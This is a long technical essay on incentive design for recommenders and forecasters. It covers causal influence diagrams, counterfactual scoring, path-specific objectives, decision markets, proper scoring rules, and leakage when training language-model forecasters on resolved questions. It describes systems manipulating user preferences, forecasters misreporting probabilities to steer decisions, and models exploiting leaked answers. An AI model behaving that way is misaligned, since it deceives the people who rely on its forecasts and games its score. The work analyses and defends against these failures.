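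Holtman gave a numerical example in an online comment. The recommender suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. A cat post gets a click with probability 0.5. The first panda post gets a click with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks it becomes fond of pandas and clicks every panda post after that. A sequence of five cat posts earns 0.97 clicks on average and a sequence of five panda posts earns 2, so a recommender scored on clicks shows pandas.

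The repair changes only the score. The recommender now earns the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for a user with the original opinions:

```
                            +-----------------------------------+
                            |                                   v
original opinions ---> user model ····> posts shown ----> predicted clicks
        |                                    |
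        |                                    v
        +-------------------------> influenced opinions
```

No arrow leaves the influenced opinions, so they can't be on a path to the score, and there is no longer a control incentive on them. The response incentive remains because the user model still has a path to the posts and now affects the score directly.

In Holtman's example, the predicted score for five panda posts is only 0.66, because the model gives each of them a probability of 0.4. The recommender therefore shows cats. If the user had liked pandas from the start, with a click probability of 0.6, the recommender would show pandas. By showing cats, the site gets 0.97 clicks per user when it could have had 2.

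### A forecaster scored against a panel

For the bankruptcy forecast, the repair could use a panel of credit analysts who estimate each company's probability of failure without seeing the forecaster's answer. The estimate could also come from a statistical model that its owner has stopped updating. This estimate is called the *reference*, written $m$. If the forecaster answers $q$, its loss is $(q-m)^2$, whether or not the company fails.

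```
   +---------> panel's estimate -------------+
   |                                         v
finances ----> accounts ····> answer ----> score
   |                            |
   |                            v
   +---------------------> world state
```

The answer still affects the world state, but the world state no longer affects the score, so there is no control incentive on the world state. The accounts are still requisite, because the finances affect both the accounts and the panel's estimate. In the first bankruptcy example, a panel that ignores the possible alarm would estimate 0.1. Announcing 0.95 would then give the forecaster a penalty of 0.7225 instead of a better score.

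The panel must finish its estimate before anyone shows it the forecaster's answer. Otherwise the answer could affect the estimate, and the forecaster would have a control incentive on the panel's beliefs because it could improve its score by persuading the panel.

The forecaster's best answer is the average reference given the accounts, so in effect it forecasts the panel's estimate. Suppose a weak company has a 0.4 chance of failing, but the panel always says 0.3 for companies like it. A forecaster that could work out the correct figure would lose 0.01 by reporting it instead of 0.3, so it does better by repeating the panel's error.

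Random errors in the panel's estimates do less damage. If the panel gives 0.3 for half of these companies and 0.5 for the other half, and nothing in the accounts distinguishes the halves, the forecaster's best answer is 0.4. Scored against what happens when nobody reads a forecast, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.24 and the panel's is 0.25. The panel therefore limits the forecaster through the errors that its estimates share. In the extreme case, where the panel gives every company the same figure, the forecaster has no reason to read the accounts.

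Scoring against a panel's estimate makes it easier to train on questions about the distant future, since a panel can estimate today what a climate policy will achieve in 100 years. However, nobody can check the panel's estimates on those questions.

### A reference that has absorbed earlier answers

Scoring against a model's estimate works only if the estimate doesn't already contain the effects it is supposed to leave out. For the recommender, *Agent Incentives* requires the model to predict what the original user would click, without including changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. It suggests training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if users saw it alone. Carey and colleagues had proposed in 2020 either showing one post to each user or assuming that posts don't affect one another. Holtman objected that the assumption is false in practice and that showing one post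 per user leaves very little data.

The panda example shows what happens when a developer ignores the condition. Suppose the training data come from users who were shown up to five panda posts in a row. Users received an average of 2.6 suggestions and clicked 2, because those who clicked the first post went on to click the rest. A model fitted to the overall rate gives panda posts a click probability of 0.77, above the 0.5 for cats, and the repaired recommender goes back to showing pandas.

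*Discovering Agents* (2022) criticised the repaired recommender on these grounds. If its model is learned from past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to posts will change the predicted clicks and therefore the posts it shows. In the example, if panda posts stopped making people fond of pandas, the click probability estimated from new data would be 0.4 and the recommender would switch to cats. *Discovering Agents* treats this kind of adaptation as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. The diagram does not show this because it treats the rule for predicting clicks as fixed, but the rule depends on how people's opinions change.

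A bankruptcy model can go wrong in the same way. In the first bankruptcy example, if half of the records date from years when an alarming forecast was public, the failure rate in the records is 0.525. A model fitted to them gives 0.525 as the reference, and the forecaster announces it. That is high enough to alarm the lenders again, so 95 per cent of the companies fail. The current forecast has no effect on the reference, but earlier forecasts raised it by causing some of the failures in the records.

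The control incentive returns if the forecaster's reward also includes later scores and the owner keeps refitting the model. The forecaster's answer can then affect whether the company fails, and through that the new records, the next reference and the next score.

Freezing the model before publishing the first forecast keeps forecasts from affecting the model's training data, but the model can become outdated. If bankruptcy law changes, its estimates will still reflect the old law, and the forecaster will have an incentive to match them. The owner could update the model with outcomes from cases where the forecast was randomly hidden, but that would mean hiding some forecasts, which scoring against a model was meant to avoid.

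### Influence without an incentive

Scoring against a clean reference doesn't stop the posts from changing opinions or lenders from reading the forecast. Armstrong and Gorman made this objection in the post that prompted the name "instrumental control incentive".

One example is a mobile game in which a system picks an opponent for each new player and is scored on how much the player then spends. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may blame the weapon and buy it. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers score the system on predicted purchases, calculated as if the match had left the player's ranking of the weapons unchanged but had all its other effects.

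This works if the player is choosing between a plain sword and a flashy one that costs more and is no better. With the original ranking, the player would buy the plain one, so the system gains nothing by choosing an opponent with the flashy one.

Holding the player's ranking of weapons fixed may not work if the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching a skilled opponent use a mace also teaches the player how to fight with one, so the player's knowledge and ranking change together. The system has to predict what a player would buy after learning about maces but still ranking the weapons as before, and it has never seen such a player. Its data fit the theory that purchases follow the ranking and the theory that purchases follow knowledge equally well. If it uses the second theory, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its estimate, and it keeps choosing opponents with maces.

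More data would include a few unusual players, such as an artist who doesn't notice how strong the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then choose everyone's opponents based on how those few behaved.

In the comments, one of the diagram's authors accepted that a system may influence a variable as a side effect, especially if the variable is statistically linked to the score. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse, because the system could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The author conceded that there might be subtleties there.

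Carey and colleagues had already warned in the 2020 paper that the absence of an incentive is meaningful in practice only if no variable acts as a proxy for another, and the game shows that a variable can easily become one.

A panel that reads a company's file is less exposed to this problem than a statistical model. If weak accounts, alarming forecasts and withdrawn loans always occurred together in the past, the data contain no weak companies whose lenders stayed. A model's estimate of how such a company would do is an extrapolation, and several different estimates will fit the data. An analyst on the panel may at least know how companies fail.

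But the simpler side effect remains whatever reference is used. Suppose the panel correctly estimates that a company has a 0.6 chance of failing. The forecaster answers 0.6 because that best matches the panel. Lenders see a figure above 0.5 and withdraw, and the probability of failure rises to 0.95.

"The forecaster doesn't manipulate the event" can therefore mean three things, each of which needs different evidence:

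| Claim about a variable | What would establish it | Recommender scored on predicted clicks, for users' opinions | Forecaster scored against a panel, for the company's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has no incentive to influence it | No directed path from the decision through the variable to the score, in a diagram that also shows where the reference comes from | True if the user model is clean | True if the panel is independent of the answers |
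| The system doesn't influence it | No directed path from the decision to the variable | False | False, if lenders read the forecast |
| The system doesn't influence it harmfully | Knowledge of how the variable reacts to the answers the system will actually give | Depends on the posts | True for an answer of 0.1, false for 0.6 |

The second claim implies the other two. The first implies neither of the others but is still useful. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, under the paper's formal definition of intention, only if the outcome lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility. Without such a path, any harm the forecaster does to the company is unintended in this sense. The company fails whether or not the forecaster intended it, but the difference may matter to lenders deciding how far to trust the forecast.

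### Scoring only the permitted paths

The repaired recommender ignores everything that happens after the user sees the posts. That may exclude too much, since a site's operators may reasonably want to credit the recommender when users come back because the recommendations were good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a score that counts some effects of an action and leaves out others.

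The first step is to identify the *delicate* parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs are one example, because designers have no agreed ranking of them to reward. The market price of an asset is another, because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

A *path-specific objective* then scores an action $a$ by the utility it would bring if the delicate variable $Z$ behaved as it would under some default action $\bar{a}$:

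$$U_{Z_{\bar{a}}}(a).$$

Everything outside $Z$ reacts to the real action. Since $a$ can't affect the value of $Z$ used in the score, there is no control incentive on $Z$. Designers can estimate that value by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a rule for how $Z$ changes by itself, or by holding $Z$ at its present value, as the frozen user model does.

In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with the path-specific objective, whose score assumes the person stays on the path, takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short route, so it responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

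Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users became more interested in whatever they saw, and that those who got good recommendations used the site more. They treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as a permitted path. Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably changing loyalty. These defaults added less than 15 per cent to training time.

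Preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were random. Showing people what they like made them like it more, whatever the system's incentives. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove and that earlier methods, including the frozen user model, implicitly depended on it. They suspect that political beliefs are fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many sides. Lenders who withdraw at a forecast of 0.5 are not stable in this sense, because a forecast can trigger withdrawals without being aimed at them.

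The permitted effect is also hard to measure when a system acts over several steps, because experiments alone can't isolate the effect along chosen paths. Designers then need a simulator or further assumptions. A single forecast is easier to handle because, if the default is "no forecast" and the delicate variable is the readers' reaction, designers can observe the outcome they need for scoring by hiding the forecast from readers. Everitt and colleagues accordingly list counterfactual oracles alongside path-specific objectives among the methods that remove control incentives.

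Permitted paths are also less useful for a forecaster than for a recommender. If designers counted engineers' repairs as a good effect of bridge forecasts and let the score reflect them, the forecaster would again report 0.2, which is just high enough to trigger a repair, instead of 0.6.

### Impact as a separate test

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, the extended paper in Carey's thesis, brings side effects into the theory through the impact incentive, which also covers influence that raises the score.

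Control incentives and impact incentives give different results for the company with a 0.6 chance of failure. The forecaster's only optimal answer is 0.6, and that answer drives away the lenders. There is no control incentive on the failure, because the score would be the same if the lenders had stayed. The impact incentive is meant to capture this influence, because it follows from the best answer. Its test must therefore be wider than the test for a control incentive. It requires a directed path from the decision to the variable, but that path need not continue to the score. The rain forecaster has neither incentive on the weather, because no such path exists.

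Removing every impact incentive from a bankruptcy forecast would require stopping people from acting on it, so the test is more useful as a list of variables to check. Any variable downstream of the forecast, such as lenders' confidence or a manager's decision to close, may change even if the forecaster isn't trying to influence it. Someone has to find out how these variables react before relying on the repaired score.

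## Forecasts conditional on the decision they inform

Besides scoring against a panel, which keeps readers' reactions out of the score, one can make the reaction part of the question. When a forecast informs a decision, such as whether a regulator rescues a company, the forecaster can give one probability of failure with a rescue and another without. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call this a *conditional forecast*. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which already predicts future temperatures separately for several air pollution scenarios.

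### Two answers where no single answer is correct

In a simplified example from the same paper, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above 1/2. Distancing always prevents the infections, and they always occur without it. A forecast above 1/2 therefore leads to few infections, so 0 would have been correct. A forecast of 1/2 or less leads to many, so 1 would have been correct. No forecast is right, as with the regulator who rescued every company that had an alarming forecast.

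A conditional forecast gives 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The policy makers compare the two figures and choose distancing, so infections stay low. Both figures are correct, and they would still be correct if the policy makers had chosen not to impose distancing.

For the regulator's companies, the correct pair of forecasts is 0.9 without a rescue and 0.1 with one. For the dangerous bridge, it is 0.6 without a repair and 0.05 with one. The counterfactual oracle publishes only the 0.6, which looks far too high once engineers have repaired the bridge. Publishing the pair gives engineers the same warning, and the 0.05 agrees with the record of repaired bridges.

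### Forecast-invariance

Write $F$ for the forecast, $A$ for the decision and $Y$ for the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the target *forecast-invariant* if

$$P(Y \mid A, \mathrm{do}(F)) = P(Y \mid A),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(F)$ means that someone sets the forecast from outside. Once we know whether the regulator rescued the company, it makes no difference to the chance of failure which forecast the regulator had read.

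The condition on the graph is that $A$ d-separates $F$ from $Y$. It can fail if the forecast affects the outcome by another route, for instance because lenders read it too, or if the decision and the outcome have a hidden common cause. Suppose the regulator has private knowledge of each company. If it reads an alarming forecast and still does nothing, it probably knows something reassuring, so the chance of failure given no rescue depends on the forecast. The decision is a collider here because it depends on both the forecast and the private knowledge, as the barometer reading depended on both the pressure and a fault.

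By the paper's first theorem, three conditions are equivalent for a given graph: $A$ d-separates the forecast $F$ from the target $Y$, the target is forecast-invariant in every model that fits the graph, and every such model has a correct conditional forecast. The first condition implies the other two because, under d-separation, $P(Y \mid A)$ doesn't change with the forecast, so reporting it is correct. Unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's argument, this one doesn't require people to react continuously.

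For the other half, suppose the graph contains a route from the forecast to the outcome that avoids the decision. Take two different probabilities of failure, say 0.1 and 0.9. One can build a model in which the route carries only whether the forecast gives 0.9 for at least one option. If it does, the company fails with probability 0.1, and otherwise with probability 0.9, whatever the regulator decides. Every forecast is then wrong for some option that can occur. Some models with such a route still have a correct forecast, but the graph alone can't guarantee one.

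If lenders also react, the forecaster can include their decisions in $A$. The forecaster then needs a probability for each combination of decisions, which means four for one regulator and one lender with two options each, and 2,048 for one regulator and ten lenders. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. A conditional forecast suits a decision by one identifiable body much better than a reaction spread over a market.

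### Steering towards the predictable option

Forecast-invariance guarantees that a correct answer exists, but the forecaster's incentive to give it depends on the scoring rule. The simplest rule applies squared error to the forecast for the option the regulator chose, once the outcome is known.

```
finances ----> accounts ····> answer ----------> score
   |                            |                ^ ^
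   |                            v                | |
   |                        decision ------------+ |
   |                            |                  |
   |                            v                  |
   +-----------------------> outcome --------------+
```

The answer is now a pair of probabilities. The diagram still admits a response incentive on the accounts. The answer can affect the outcome only through the decision, so with the decision held fixed, the forecaster is in the same position as the rain forecaster. But the answer does affect the decision, and the decision determines which of the two probabilities is scored. The diagram therefore has a directed path from the answer through the decision to the score, and it admits a control incentive on the decision.

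Suppose a company will fail with probability 0.5 if the regulator rescues it and 0.99 if not. A rescue costs money, so the regulator carries one out only if the forecast risk of failure is lower with a rescue than without. If the forecaster honestly announces 0.5 and 0.99, the regulator rescues the company, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the forecaster instead announces 0.99 for both options, the regulator does not rescue the company, and the forecaster's expected loss is only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

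To check for a control incentive, we can hold the false answer fixed and suppose the regulator acts as if it had read the honest one. The regulator then rescues the company, and the score compares the false figure of 0.99 with a true probability of 0.5. The expected loss rises from 0.0099 to 0.49² + 0.25 = 0.4901, so the forecaster has a control incentive on the decision. A rescue makes the outcome harder to predict whenever it leaves the company with a chance of failure between 1 and 99 per cent, so this forecaster has reason to argue against nearly every rescue.

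As with the alarming bankruptcy forecasts, an audit would find nothing wrong. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast *observationally correct*, meaning correct for the options that can occur, but not *counterfactually correct*, meaning correct for the others. In their example, a forecaster that finds traffic on Route A hard to predict forecasts a terrible jam there. All the drivers take the more predictable Route B, and nobody finds out that Route A would have been clear.

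A forecaster can also gain by misreporting the probability for the chosen option, which is the one that gets scored. In another of the paper's examples, an event has probability 0.5 under one option and 0.25 under the other. The decision-maker takes the second, more predictable option only if the forecast is at most 0.4 for the first and at least 0.4 for the second. Honest forecasts lead to the first option and an expected squared error of 0.25. Announcing 0.4 for both, which is wrong for each, leads to the second option and an expected squared error of 0.21. The paper proves that under a mild condition, which squared error meets, every scoring rule of this ordinary kind fails to make honesty the best strategy for some way of making the decision.

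### Dividing the score by the odds

Economists and computer scientists had encountered this problem in *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision market runs one prediction market for each option. The decision-maker chooses the option with the best forecast, and the exchange cancels all trades in the other markets. Othman and Sandholm first analysed the incentive problem in 2010.

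In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B 80 per cent. An expert agrees with B's figure but believes A's should be 70. Correcting only A's figure earns the expert nothing, because the manager will still hire B. If the expert first pushes B's figure below 70 and then corrects A's, the manager hires A and the expert collects the reward for the correction.

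Their repair has two parts. The decision-maker picks the option by a random draw, in which the forecasts set the odds and every option has some chance. The score for the chosen option is then divided by the probability that the draw gave it. Let $\phi_a$ be the probability of option $a$ and $L_a$ the expected squared error of the forecast for it. Before the draw, the expected loss is

$$\sum_a \phi_a \cdot \frac{L_a}{\phi_a} = \sum_a L_a.$$

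When the draw is less likely to pick an option, its forecast is scored less often, but the score is proportionally larger. The forecaster's expected loss is therefore the same as if someone had tried every option and scored every forecast, so only the honest pair of forecasts minimizes it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) extends this result to markets in which experts trade contracts.

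Suppose the regulator follows the forecast nine times in ten and does the opposite once in ten.

| Failure forecast with and without rescue | Chance of a rescue | Expected loss, ordinary score | Expected loss, score divided by the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.99 (honest) | 0.9 | 0.226 | 0.260 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.500 |

The random draw alone doesn't make honesty pay, as the ordinary score shows. The division does.

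We repeat the test for a control incentive, adding a node between the answer and the decision for the odds. We keep the honest answer but set the odds to those the false answer would have produced. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.25/0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0099/0.9, which is still 0.260, so there is no control incentive on the odds. The diagram still admits one, because it has a path from the answer through the odds to the score, but the scoring rule removes the incentive. The response incentive also becomes stronger, because the forecaster now has reason to study the accounts for what they show about both options.

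This protection is more fragile than a missing arrow because the draw and the division must use the same probability. If only the draw changed, and the division still used the probability for the honest answer, the expected loss would fall from 0.260 to 0.117. Under the formal test, the drawn decision taken by itself therefore still has a control incentive. This incentive does no harm as long as the forecaster can influence the draw only through its probability.

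But suppose the regulator promises to depart from the forecast one time in ten but does so only one time in a hundred. If the score is still divided by the promised probability, the honest pair has an expected loss of 0.276 and the false pair 0.060, so the forecaster again gets a lower expected loss by steering the decision.

### What the random draws cost

A regulator that promises to leave a random tenth of companies alone has a strong incentive to break that promise. Of 1,000 companies like this one, 500 would fail if the regulator rescued them all, and about 549 would fail if it kept the promise. In the case of the two developers, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a manager's promise to occasionally hire the slower one is not credible.

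They also prove that no scoring rule can make honesty the only best report about every option if there is an option the decision-maker never chooses. Suppose two experts disagree only about that option. Any given report earns both the same expected score, so no rule can make each expert do strictly better by reporting their own belief than by reporting the other's.

Choosing the unwanted option less often saves companies but makes the scores more erratic. If the regulator leaves a company alone by chance, with a probability of one in ten, and the company survives against a forecast of 0.99, the loss of 0.98 is divided by 0.1 and becomes 9.8. The standard deviation of the loss on one company is 0.08 under the ordinary score and 0.31 after the division. If the regulator departs from the forecast only once in a hundred times, the standard deviation after the division rises to 0.98, and a system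 that learns from these scores needs about ten times as many scores to average out the noise.

When experts are paid according to their scores, dividing a score by the probability of choosing the option also raises the largest possible payment. Chen and colleagues use this to set the probabilities. If an expert could earn at most $1,000 on an option before the division and the budget is $20,000, the option needs at least a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen. The decision-maker gives every option its minimum probability and adds the remainder to the favourite. With more than 20 such options, the minimums add up to more than 1, so no set of probabilities fits the budget.

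This drawback is easier to accept when a wrong decision does little damage. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used scores of this kind in simulations to train several learning agents, each with part of the information needed for a decision (*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*).

### Paying for the result

A decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best can still get an honest recommendation, but *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that paying the expert for accuracy can prevent this. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes, and another leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under a quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

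They conclude that the expert should hold shares in the result. In the regulator's case, a share could pay $1 if the company survives, with a price that starts at zero and rises with every purchase, so that $q$ shares cost $q^2/2$. If the company survives with probability $s$, the expert expects to gain

$$qs - \frac{q^2}{2},$$

which is highest at $q = s$, where it equals $s^2/2$. With a rescue, $s$ is 0.5 and the gain is 0.125. Without one, $s$ is 0.01 and the gain is close to zero. The expert recommends the rescue and buys half a share, which reveals the 0.5. Doubling this payment gives the principal-aligned rule for the product launch.

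Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring rule that always elicits the best recommendation can give an expert a strict incentive to report only the expected benefit of the recommended option, and not its other consequences. The decision maker also learns nothing reliable about the option it rejects. With several experts, the rule must not let anyone profit if the chosen option fails, which rules out an ordinary prediction market.

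Shares also leave the forecaster with a control incentive, in this case to help the company survive. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) assumes that experts can affect the future only by influencing the decision. A forecaster who had other ways to keep the company alive would have reason to use them, whatever the regulator decided.

### Separating accuracy from predictability

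Boeken and colleagues propose two ways to score forecasters. One starts with a score equal to the decision's value to the decision-maker. This never rewards a misleading forecast, but it doesn't reward an accurate one either, since announcing 0.2 with a rescue and 0.3 without leads to the same rescue as the honest pair. They therefore add a reward for accuracy, which must be too small to make a worse option attractive.

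In the example, survival is worth 1 and a rescue raises its probability by 0.49. If the accuracy payment is 0.4 × (1 − squared error), the honest pair earns 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.8 on average, and the pair that prevents the rescue earns about 0.41. The regulator needs no random draws, but it has to know in advance that its options differ by more than 0.4. The paper suggests this may be reasonable for high-risk, high-reward choices such as a dangerous operation. The control incentive on survival remains here too.

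Their other proposal removes the reward for predictability itself. For a forecast $q$ and a true probability $p$, the expected loss is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, and steering pays only because the forecaster can choose an option with a small second term. A rule that charged $(q-p)^2$ alone would leave nothing to gain, but the decision-maker doesn't know $p$. With a batch of $n$ similar cases in which the same option was taken, it can use the observed frequency $\hat p$ and charge

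$$(\hat p - q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The last term corrects for chance variation in the observed frequency, so the average charge is exactly $(q-p)^2$, which is zero for a correct forecast. The charge for a single batch can be negative. If six of ten rescued companies fail after a forecast of 0.5, the charge is 0.01 − 0.027, or about −0.017.

This rule doesn't need forecast-invariance, only the existence of a correct forecast. In the first bankruptcy example, the calm forecast of 0.1 and the alarming one of 0.95 would both receive no penalty, so the forecaster would no longer gain by causing alarm but would have no reason to prefer the calm forecast either. In the rescue example, the false pair of 0.99 and 0.99 also receives no penalty if the regulator always follows the forecast, because the regulator then never attempts a rescue that would test it. Deciding rescues by random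 draw breaks the tie, and the false pair then receives an average penalty of 0.024 if the regulator rescues one company in ten.

The formula needs at least two cases for each option taken, and they must share the same probabilities. These conditions are plausible for infections in many similar towns but much less so for a single large company.

Competition between forecasters can remove the predictability term without anyone having to estimate it. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters play a zero-sum game, and the decision-maker takes the option for which any of them gives the most favourable forecast. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the best option. With two forecasters who each receive their own score minus the other's, the term $p(1-p)$ is the same for both and cancels. If one announces 0.99 for both options and the other is honest, the regulator follows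 the honest forecast of 0.5 and rescues the company. The first forecaster then finishes 0.24 behind on average.

This works less well if one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose the rival mistakenly announces 0.7 with a rescue and 0.6 without. A better-informed forecaster who honestly announces 0.5 and 0.99 causes the rescue and wins by 0.04. If it instead announces 0.99 for both, the regulator relies on the rival's 0.6 and leaves the company alone. The better-informed forecaster then wins by 0.15, because the rival's error is larger without a rescue.

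## Language models trained on questions that have already resolved

The forecasters in the previous sections answer while the event is still open, so their designers have to stop the answer from affecting the event or the score. Designers can also prevent these effects by asking only about events that are already over. People who follow the news can't forecast such events, but a language model can if they happened after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training text ends. Developers can ask the model in December whether a company failed in June, give it only articles from the spring, and score the answer immediately. They call this *backtesting*.

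### Training with a proper score

Developers now use past questions to train models as well as to test them. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and later added about 100,000 program-generated questions. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces several answers to the same question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was the negative of the forecast's squared error.

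On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the trained model had an average squared error of 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its answers. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202 and the market price scored 0.151. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the trained model made $52 on stakes of $433, almost entirely on questions where the market was unsure.

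Training can remove a proper score's incentive to report true probabilities. GRPO, a common training method, divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. With two sampled answers, the one nearer the outcome then always gets +1 and the other −1, however far apart they are. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the model samples the answers 0.7 and 1. The answer 0.7 has the lower expected loss, 0.21 against 0.30. After the division, though, the answer 1 earns +1 seven times in ten and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.4 and the answer 0.7 averages −0.4. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty. Turtel and colleagues saw the same tendency with four sampled answers. With the division, 39.3 per cent of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9 per cent without it.

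Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that don't list the possible answers, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. One language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, another checked them, and 52,183 remained. The forecaster gives a name and a probability $q$ that the name is right. It earns $2q - q^2$ if the name is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. This is the same formula as the principal-aligned rule for the product launch.

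That rule gives very little reward for a good guess on a hard question. If the name has probability $p$ of being right, a model that honestly reports $q = p$ has an expected reward of $p^2$, or 0.0025 when $p$ is 0.05. The model trained on this rule alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added 1 for a correct name, which raises the expected reward to $p + p^2$, or 0.0525. The bonus doesn't depend on $q$, so reporting an honest probability still maximises the expected reward, and "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the final model had a better probability score than an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model made similar gains over larger untrained models on 293 questions from the forecasting platform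 Metaculus.

### An outcome older than the answer

The diagram for this kind of training has the same shape as the rain diagram.

```
earlier events ----> dated articles ····> answer ----> score
      |                                                  ^
      +-----------------> outcome -----------------------+
```

An answer given in December can't change what happened in June, so no model with this graph has a control incentive on the outcome. Such a model can still have a response incentive on the articles.

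Training a model on questions that have already resolved costs less than hiding answers or paying a panel. The model gets an immediate score for every answer, based on what happened.

However, the order of events that prevents control also allows a new fault. Tomorrow's rain can't affect this evening's barometer reading, but an event from June can affect anything written since June. If some of that later text gets in among the articles, the diagram changes:

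```
earlier events ----> dated articles ····> answer ----> score
      |                                     ^            ^
      v                                     :            |
   outcome --------> later text ············+            |
      |                                                  |
      +--------------------------------------------------+
```

The graph now has a directed path from the outcome, through text written after the outcome, to the answer, and that text is requisite. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on the outcome. The best policy is to look for the result in the text and answer 0 or 1.

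This can also weaken the response incentive that users want. In the example with sound and weak companies, a forecaster that reads the accounts has an expected loss of 0.165 when nobody reacts to its answers. If later text reveals the result for 40 per cent of the companies, the loss falls to 0.099 with no improvement in forecasting, and the benefit of reading the accounts falls from 0.0225 to 0.0135. If the text reveals every result, the forecaster has no reason to read the accounts. It still has no reason to cause a bankruptcy, but its skill at finding results is useless on a live question because nobody has written the later text yet.

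### Which evidence is legitimate

Evidence is legitimate if the outcome had no effect on it. In the diagram, any arrow from the outcome, except the one to the score, is a possible leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes *feature leakage*, where the forecaster's inputs contain information not available at the time, from *parametric leakage*, where the model learned the answers during training.

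The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. If a question about whether something will happen before a future date has already resolved, the answer must be yes. For example, one set of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that set revealed their answers in this way, as did at least 10 per cent of those in another. Developers can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now.

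A market price from before the event is legitimate by this test, because the outcome did not affect it. But a model that copies the price will match the human crowd without forecasting anything, and Paleka and colleagues warn that comparing such a model with the crowd is circular. Whether to hide the price depends on whether the purpose is to get the best forecast or to measure the model's forecasting ability.

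### How much leaks

Many backtests let the model search the web with a filter that is supposed to exclude pages published after the question opened. Paleka and colleagues gave examples of the filter failing. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned articles on American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Even old pages can leak information about later events, because today's search engine chooses and ranks them.

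El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured the problem on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. With the date filter on, at least one page directly revealed the answer for 41 per cent of questions on Google and 55 per cent on DuckDuckGo. Some pages, such as a database of missile launches, had been updated since publication, and some old articles had a sidebar with recent headlines. Others had the wrong date. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran leaked the answer by omission, because it ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

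They then tested an open model on 93 questions that each had at least one revealing page. Its average squared error was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly, so the clean pages hardly helped and the apparent skill came from the leaks. The effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller, since all 93 questions had a leak. The same model judged which pages leaked, although its labels mostly agreed with those of human checkers.

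Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, compared search results saved before events with results retrieved afterwards. Every two days, they saved results from four search services for 150 open market questions. After the events, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions with date filters on. Depending on the service, these later results effectively revealed the outcome for 43 to 92 per cent of questions. One model had a squared error of 0.080 using the leakiest of these results and 0.224 using results saved before the event.

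Better filters reduce leaks, but *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37 per cent of 10,000 search results still leaked after filtering. A forecaster may read dozens of results for each question. If it read 50 and leaks were independent, it would see at least one leak on about half of its questions. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make that fraction lower.

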